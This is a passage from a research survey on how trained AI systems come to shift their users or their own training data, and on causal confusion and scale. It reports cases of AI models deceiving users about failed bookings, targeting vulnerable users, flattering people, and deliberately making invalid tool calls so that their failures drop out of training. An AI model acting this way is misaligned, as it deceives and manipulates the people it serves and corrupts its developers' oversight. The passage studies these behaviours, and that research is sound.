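Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment. If a learner gives up some reward now, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors learners that make this sacrifice. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to almost the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating.

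They then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in that type, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them, so some shift occurred however the recommender was trained. In each of 20 trials, 20 recommenders learned to predict clicks. The experiment compared training with and without selecting recommenders for accuracy every ten steps.

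With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the readership and its interests changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. An accurate recommender might change its readers more even without being rewarded for it, so the fair comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused more shift than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors could benefit from changing their readers.

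Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift here. Each copy of the site developed its own readership, so a recommender that moved to another copy needed to make different predictions. Real audiences also differ, which limits the method outside simple tests.

### Estimating how recommenders change tastes

Engineers can't observe people's preferences directly, so *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also used simulated users. The paper represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and made users more predictable when their tastes were near either of two directions. Predictable users engage more, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those directions.

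One recommender maximized engagement with the next item only. Another maximized engagement over the whole interaction, and a third did the same with a penalty for changing users' preferences. The table shows how well the chosen items matched the preferences users had at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
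|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender changed people's tastes only as a side effect, since its objective gave no credit for later effects. The second shifted users' tastes much further and concentrated them in one region, and training rewarded it for doing so. The items these users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes.

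The penalty kept users closer to where they started but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommender was trained on all three measures, so its high scores on the last two are partly to be expected.

A company would have to estimate these figures from past clicks. A model trained on simulated click records ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the total over the three measures for one trained without the penalty, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders have this incentive. Real users may also resist manipulation. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their preferences.

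A user's feed can change even if their tastes haven't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a study built on a field experiment, describes a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a category. It rarely shows that category, so it gets little evidence that could correct the estimate. A temporary campaign that shows more of the category supplies that evidence, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends. The system's outputs have changed the data it later receives, but the user may have liked the category all along.

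### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already gone through safety training, but harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds. It learned to tell users that a ticket booking had succeeded when it had failed, because they couldn't see the error and gave good ratings.

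In therapy-style chats, the experimenters made some users reward the model for encouraging harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often showed no change.

These chats lasted for only one reply, so the model got its ratings by pleasing people as they already were. A different test rewarded it for changing them. Simulated users who were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, asked the model whether they should. They made a choice after its reply and rated a later message. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge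 that this setup is unrealistic, and all of the users were language models.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model went from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 participants discuss a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of them, chosen at random, talked to a sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, this half rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and trusted it more.

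The experimenters made the chatbot sycophantic on purpose, so no training process had rewarded it for changing these people's minds. Training on the participants' ratings would reward agreement. It would also reward changing minds only if people who changed their minds gave higher ratings than people who heard the same flattery but didn't change theirs. The averages don't show whether this happened.

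Evidence from ordinary use shows a similar pattern but can't establish the cause. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. Some users acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. The researchers confirmed no cases of distorted value judgments, but they could detect one only if the user recognized it in the same conversation.

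### Deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the model, although some expert testers had felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

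*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that Meta's researchers trained to attract the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became more cheerful, and it began ending conversations for no reason. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People tend to give hearts when a pleasant chat is ending, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart in the training data, and the chatbot learned to produce this sign of success.

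In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor described retraining its model on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned to keep some of its failures out of the training data. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a penalty. Training had rewarded auto-induced distribution shift, though the model changed which examples were used for training rather than changing the users. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

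In all three cases, training rewarded behavior that the developers didn't want. The published accounts report how users reacted, not whether their lasting preferences changed, so they don't show that training rewarded changing those preferences.

The way companies choose between versions could still reveal that incentive. A company that tries several models on users and keeps the one with the best figures is doing a slow form of population-based selection. If each group of users stays with one version for months, and the company selects for how often they return, a version that makes people more dependent on it can win even if no step of its training rewarded dependence. Short trials with newly assigned users would hide most of this effect, for the same reason that context swapping does, but they would also miss harms and benefits that develop slowly.

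### Which changes are illegitimate

Preventing all influence on people's preferences would rule out teaching and good advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is hard to say which influence should count as a success.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, an AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead:

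−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Now suppose the AI encourages Bob to exercise, which he hates at first and then comes to love. The ratings could be exactly the same, yet many people would approve. No formula that uses only the ratings can separate the two cases, so someone has to make a moral judgment about them.

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the opposite problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into a life that makes him miserable. The main proposals each fail in some such case:

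| Judge the AI by | Argument for | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The person living through the moment should judge it | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final preferences | People often judge better in hindsight | Rewards any change that leaves the person satisfied |
| Initial preferences | The AI should gain nothing by changing them | Can keep people from changing their minds, and makes Derek miserable |
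| Preferences the person would have had without the AI | Allows people to change naturally | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that |
| The immediate result only | The AI can't plan to profit from influence later | Clickbait pays at once |
| One privileged set of preferences | Some preferences are better founded than others | Someone has to choose which |
| Every set of preferences the person might come to have | All of them must rate the AI at least as good as no AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

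The last proposal is the safest. It would allow lessons that a student would approve of both before and after taking them. But it forbids the AI from encouraging Bob to exercise, because Bob hates exercise before he changes and would object.

Sharma and colleagues instead judge an AI's influence by whether a person's judgments and actions still fit that person's deeper values. On this view, an AI can change what people do without disempowering them. Someone who values a forest might be misled about what lives there or pressured into ranking economic growth above it, and either would count as harm. This standard works well when values are stable, but it is less useful when the AI may have influenced the values too.

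Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so there may be no set of values untouched by interaction to recover. They propose governing how preferences develop over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and remain protected from manipulation. They also note that asking people about their preferences can change the answers. An AI that seeks someone's endorsement could therefore help produce it.

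Krueger and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by trying to hide the incentive to change people instead of defining legitimate change. They point out that removing a reward for changing people's preferences is different from rewarding an AI for keeping them fixed. A good argument could still change someone's mind, but the AI would gain nothing from it. This protects people from influence that training would otherwise reward, but not from side effects such as the shift caused by the recommender that maximized only the next item's engagement.

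## Whether more data and larger models remove the problem

Many of the models that failed in the experiments above were small or learned from uniform records. The largest models learn from a very wide variety of text, images and code. Some researchers expect this variety to solve the problem, because causal relations should predict better than accidental correlations. That depends on what the data contain, and some kinds of data are insufficient in any amount.

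### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose a school records, for each student and each week, whether the teacher praised the student and whether the student's work was good.

| | Good work | Poor work |
|---|---|---|
| Praised | 40% | 10% |
| Not praised | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps praise makes students work better. Teachers praise half of the students at random, and 80% of those do good work, compared with 20% of the rest:

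P(praise) · P(good | praise) = 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4

Or perhaps good work earns praise. Half of the students do good work whatever the teacher says, and teachers praise 80% of them and 20% of the others:

P(good) · P(praise | good) = 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4

The other three cells match too. But suppose an AI tutor takes over and praises everyone. The share of students who do good work will rise to 80% if praise improves work, but stay at 50% if good work earns praise.

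A million more weeks of records would make the four percentages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same percentages. A larger network wouldn't help either, because the lowest possible prediction error is the same for both. *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* makes the same point about causal graphs. X may predict Y equally well under several graphs, although setting X changes Y in only one of them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe a more general theorem, that observations alone are almost never enough to work out the effects of every possible intervention unless we make further assumptions about how the data arose.

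More varied data can separate the two explanations. Suppose some classes get a better textbook, which raises the share of good work from 50% to 70% and has no direct effect on praise. If good work earns praise, teachers will now praise more students:

0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 62%

If praise causes good work, they will still praise 50%.

Varied data can also lead training to favor the true explanation. If good work leads to praise, a model that represents it that way has to change only one number, P(good), to account for the textbook. A model that instead predicts good work from praise has to change all three of its numbers: P(praise) rises from 50% to 62%, P(good | praise) from 80% to 90%, and P(good | no praise) from 20% to 37%. Over many such changes, the true explanation is simpler. This works only if the data include the changes and the model can tell what changed.

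### The argument against relying on scale

AI safety researchers have debated since 2022 whether causal confusion will persist in very large models. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. Developers train large models mainly by minimizing the average error in predicting a fixed collection of data.
2. The data leave out many causes of what they record. A model therefore gets the lowest error by relying on anything that correlates with the missing causes.
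3. People then use the model to make decisions, and its decisions lead to situations where those correlations no longer hold.
4. Later training, on much less data, doesn't fully correct what the model has learned.

If all four are true, the model will act on false relations, and collecting more data of the same kind won't prevent it.

The claim about missing causes is central to the argument. Suppose teachers at strict schools praise mainly good work, so praised work is good 90% of the time, while teachers at lenient schools praise everyone, so praised work is good 50% of the time. If the records don't show which kind of school each student attends, and praised students come equally from both, a model will learn that praised work is good 70% of the time, which is wrong at every school. Adding more schools may change the average, but no single figure is right for all of them.

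Large language models can often infer what the records leave out. If a teacher has praised several poor essays, a model can infer that the school is lenient and adjust its prediction. The second premise therefore exaggerates how much missing information must harm a model's predictions. But even perfect predictions at both kinds of school would not show whether praise improves anyone's work.

The argument's proponents acknowledged that its premise about later training is the least certain. They also accepted that a causally confused model could be very capable, and thought confusion was more likely to keep models from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent. Impressive performance therefore doesn't refute the argument unless it includes success in situations where the misleading correlations no longer hold.

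### Learning from other people's experiments

A stronger reply is that human records include the results of interventions as well as passive observations. People write about experiments, repairs, failed recipes and what happened when they changed one line of a program. If a teacher writes that she stopped praising her class for a month and their work stayed the same, her account gives a model evidence about an intervention that the model didn't make. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

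They tested whether an agent could learn how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments. Their simplest task had five variables, A to E, connected by a causal graph that changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had learned to choose the best variable to set. The agent learned by behavior cloning from recordings of the expert.

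In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could correlate because of a shared cause. In the test episodes, other variables influenced E mainly through D, or D was itself the best variable to set. The agent's design did not treat the five variables as interchangeable, so it could not automatically apply to D what it had learned about A. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest E or relying on correlations.

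In a version with ten variables, the agent received a cue showing which five were relevant. It learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations that never appeared in training. Follow-up tests confirmed that the agent had to intervene in the new episodes rather than only observe.

Explanations helped in a harder game, where the agent saw images of objects that differed in color, shape and texture. Only one of these properties determined which object earned a reward, and the agent had to find out which one by altering objects and picking them up. Agents learned to do this more readily if they also had to predict written explanations of each result. In another test, the rewarded object in every recorded training example was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so the examples alone couldn't show which property mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations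 about shape later chose by shape when no object was unique in all three properties.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the important property was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then find the third property by experiment, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

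These results show that a model trained only on records can learn to discover causes, but not that it will learn this from ordinary records of people at work. The expert began each episode without knowing the causal graph, so the agent could see everything the expert's later choices depended on. By contrast, if a skilled mechanic recognizes a fault by its sound, a recording of the repair may not show how to diagnose it, and self-delusion can arise. The graphs were also small and had no feedback loops, the agents had an unlimited supply of new demonstrations, and the researchers selected Chinchilla's examples for good performance. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also learn by acting to be more robust.

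### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt instead asked what an agent must have learned if it already copes well with change. In their setup, the agent observes some of the variables in a causal graph and makes one decision, and a known formula scores the result. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at one value or shifting all its values by the same amount. The agent knows what changed but can't retrain. Its regret, δ, is how far its average score falls short of the best possible.

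They proved that if an agent has low regret under every mixture of such changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. With zero regret, the reconstruction is exact. When δ is small, the error grows in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction may miss the weakest causal links.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. In the school example, suppose an agent earns one point for correctly predicting whether a student's work will be good. With probability q, someone replaces the work with poor work. Otherwise, the teacher has to praise the student. Let v be P(good | do(praise)). The work is then good with probability (1 − q) · v, so a perfect agent switches its prediction from "good" to "poor" when

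(1 − q) · v = 1/2

If it switches at q = 0.375, then

v = 1 / (2 · 0.625) = 0.8

and praise does improve work. If praise had no effect, v would be 0.5, and a perfect agent would predict poor work for any q above zero. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch slightly too early or too late, which would put our estimate of v anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

The theorem partly supports the hope that scale will produce causal knowledge. If a larger model does perform well under all these changes, it must have acquired that knowledge, however it was trained. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. An AI that did as well would need similar knowledge.

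But the theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit two causal models equally well, no method can guarantee good decisions under changes that require knowing which model is right. Richens and Everitt state that rewarding causal knowledge doesn't make it possible to learn that knowledge from data that don't contain it. The theorem therefore implies that limits on learning causes also limit how robust an agent can be.

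The theorem also doesn't imply that the network contains a diagram of causes. The causal information is in the agent's decisions under all the possible changes, and extracting it may take many tests. An agent that handles only a few kinds of change may have learned only part of the causal model, so a high score on a fixed benchmark isn't enough to show that the theorem applies.

The original proof doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's decision changes its environment, such as driving. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to these tasks and shows how to apply it to a series of decisions based on incomplete observations.

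### Imagined outcomes and real ones

Some language agents try to predict the consequences of an action before they take it, which would let them use causal knowledge from their training data without trying every option. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested how much such predictions help in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. At each of 1,590 decision points, three open models rated four possible actions with no further information, with their own prediction of each action's result, or with the true result.

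| Information about each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

All three models chose the best action more often when given the true results of actions, so they could use good information when they had it. Their own predictions made almost no difference. In one case, an agent standing at a garbage can predicted that it would find the CD it needed by going to that same garbage can. It rated this useless move above picking up the CD, which it had already seen. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. The two larger models recognized more failures, but mostly for actions they already rated lowest.

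The larger models chose better, and predictions written by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points. Those predictions evidently contained information about the game that Llama-8B lacked. This is some evidence that scale helps, though the models differ in more than size.

Qwen-27B's predictions raised its success rate over whole games from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though two thirds of the objects it predicted finding weren't there. Reminding the model of what it had seen earlier in each place produced two thirds of that gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions mostly restated the model's existing beliefs, which kept it from losing track of them. Predictions can help a model organize its knowledge, but it needs outside evidence to correct a false belief about the environment.

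### Learning from the agent's own actions

An agent can get that evidence by acting. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this without rewards. At each step of an expert's recorded task, the model generates several other actions, tries them and records what happens. On a travel website, for instance, it might enter an invalid date and see the error message. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't require the expert to say what to do in the new situations.

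The researchers used these results in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the result of each action before it learned to copy the expert. In the second, it compared the results of its own actions with the results of the expert's, explained in writing why the expert's choice was better, and learned to produce the explanation along with the action. The table gives success rates for a model with 8 billion parameters.

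| Task | Copying the expert only | Also predicting results | Also explaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Household tasks | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Household tasks in unfamiliar settings | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Using tools, with changed conditions | 6.7% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks and for all three models in the main comparison. On the shopping task, they did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. But in the last row, where tools or necessary details could be missing, the agents still failed more than 90% of the time.

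Zhang and colleagues also tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on website tasks. Larger models did better with every method. But at every size, models that had tried their own actions beat those that had only copied, so within this range a larger model didn't make up for a lack of experience.

It is less clear that the gains came from learning what actions cause. Chen and Chen cite two recent studies in which models trained to predict mismatched or meaningless results kept much of the gain. But when Zhang and colleagues had the model explain the expert's choices without seeing the results of the alternatives, success on the shopping task fell to 25.0%, well below plain imitation. The explanations evidently depended on real results, though some of the benefit of learning to predict results may come from the extra training itself.

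Reinforcement learning goes further by letting the agent practice whole tasks and rewarding success. Zhang and colleagues gave models with different earlier training the same number of reinforcement learning steps. On all three tasks, models that had learned from their own actions did better than those that had only copied the expert. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations from the task, did worst and trained erratically. Practice therefore works best as an addition to human records. In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and concluded that supervised fine-tuning leads models to memorize their training data, while reinforcement learning leads them to generalize.

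Developers of the leading language models combine all of these methods. They train a model to predict large amounts of human text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations and people's ratings. After that, they use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. Reinforcement learning used very little computing power compared with initial training in the first reasoning models, but developers have since expanded it. The 2022 argument's first premise, that models learn mainly from fixed data, therefore fits today's agents less well than it fit GPT-3. Websites and many other real settings are harder to use for this training because they rarely show whether the agent completed a task correctly.

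### What practice corrects and what it misses

Practice directly addresses compounding errors, because the agent trains in the situations its own mistakes create. It can also reveal that the agent has mistaken a correlation for a cause. For example, a driving policy that repeats its last action will stay stopped at a green light, earn no reward and learn to do something else.

It also removes the confounding that comes from an expert's hidden knowledge, because the agent chooses its actions using only chance and what it has observed. A car that sometimes braked at random would learn that braking prevents crashes. But the training method has to take into account everything the agent has observed, including its own past actions, which some of the Q-learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma ignored.

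Practice can easily miss rare conditions. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 episodes, the chance that it never appears in 5,000 episodes of training is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%

With 20,000 episodes, the chance is still about 14%. Even if the situation appears once or twice, the agent may not make the relevant mistake, or one bad result may hardly change what it does. Developers can create rare situations on purpose, but only those they think of.

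Slow human responses are harder to include in simulated practice. An episode may last minutes, while pedestrians may need months to adapt to a new kind of car. Longer episodes help only if the simulated people adapt as real people would.

The practice environment can also differ from the real world. Developers often use copies of websites and computer systems, where a wrong purchase costs nothing and a deleted file is easy to restore. Suppose none of the copies has a fraud check that locks an account after three failed payments. An agent may learn that trying again is always harmless, because it is harmless in every training episode. More practice in the same copies, or a larger model, will only make the agent more confident of this. To learn otherwise, it needs either practice somewhere that has the check or a warning from human text that it applies at the right moment.
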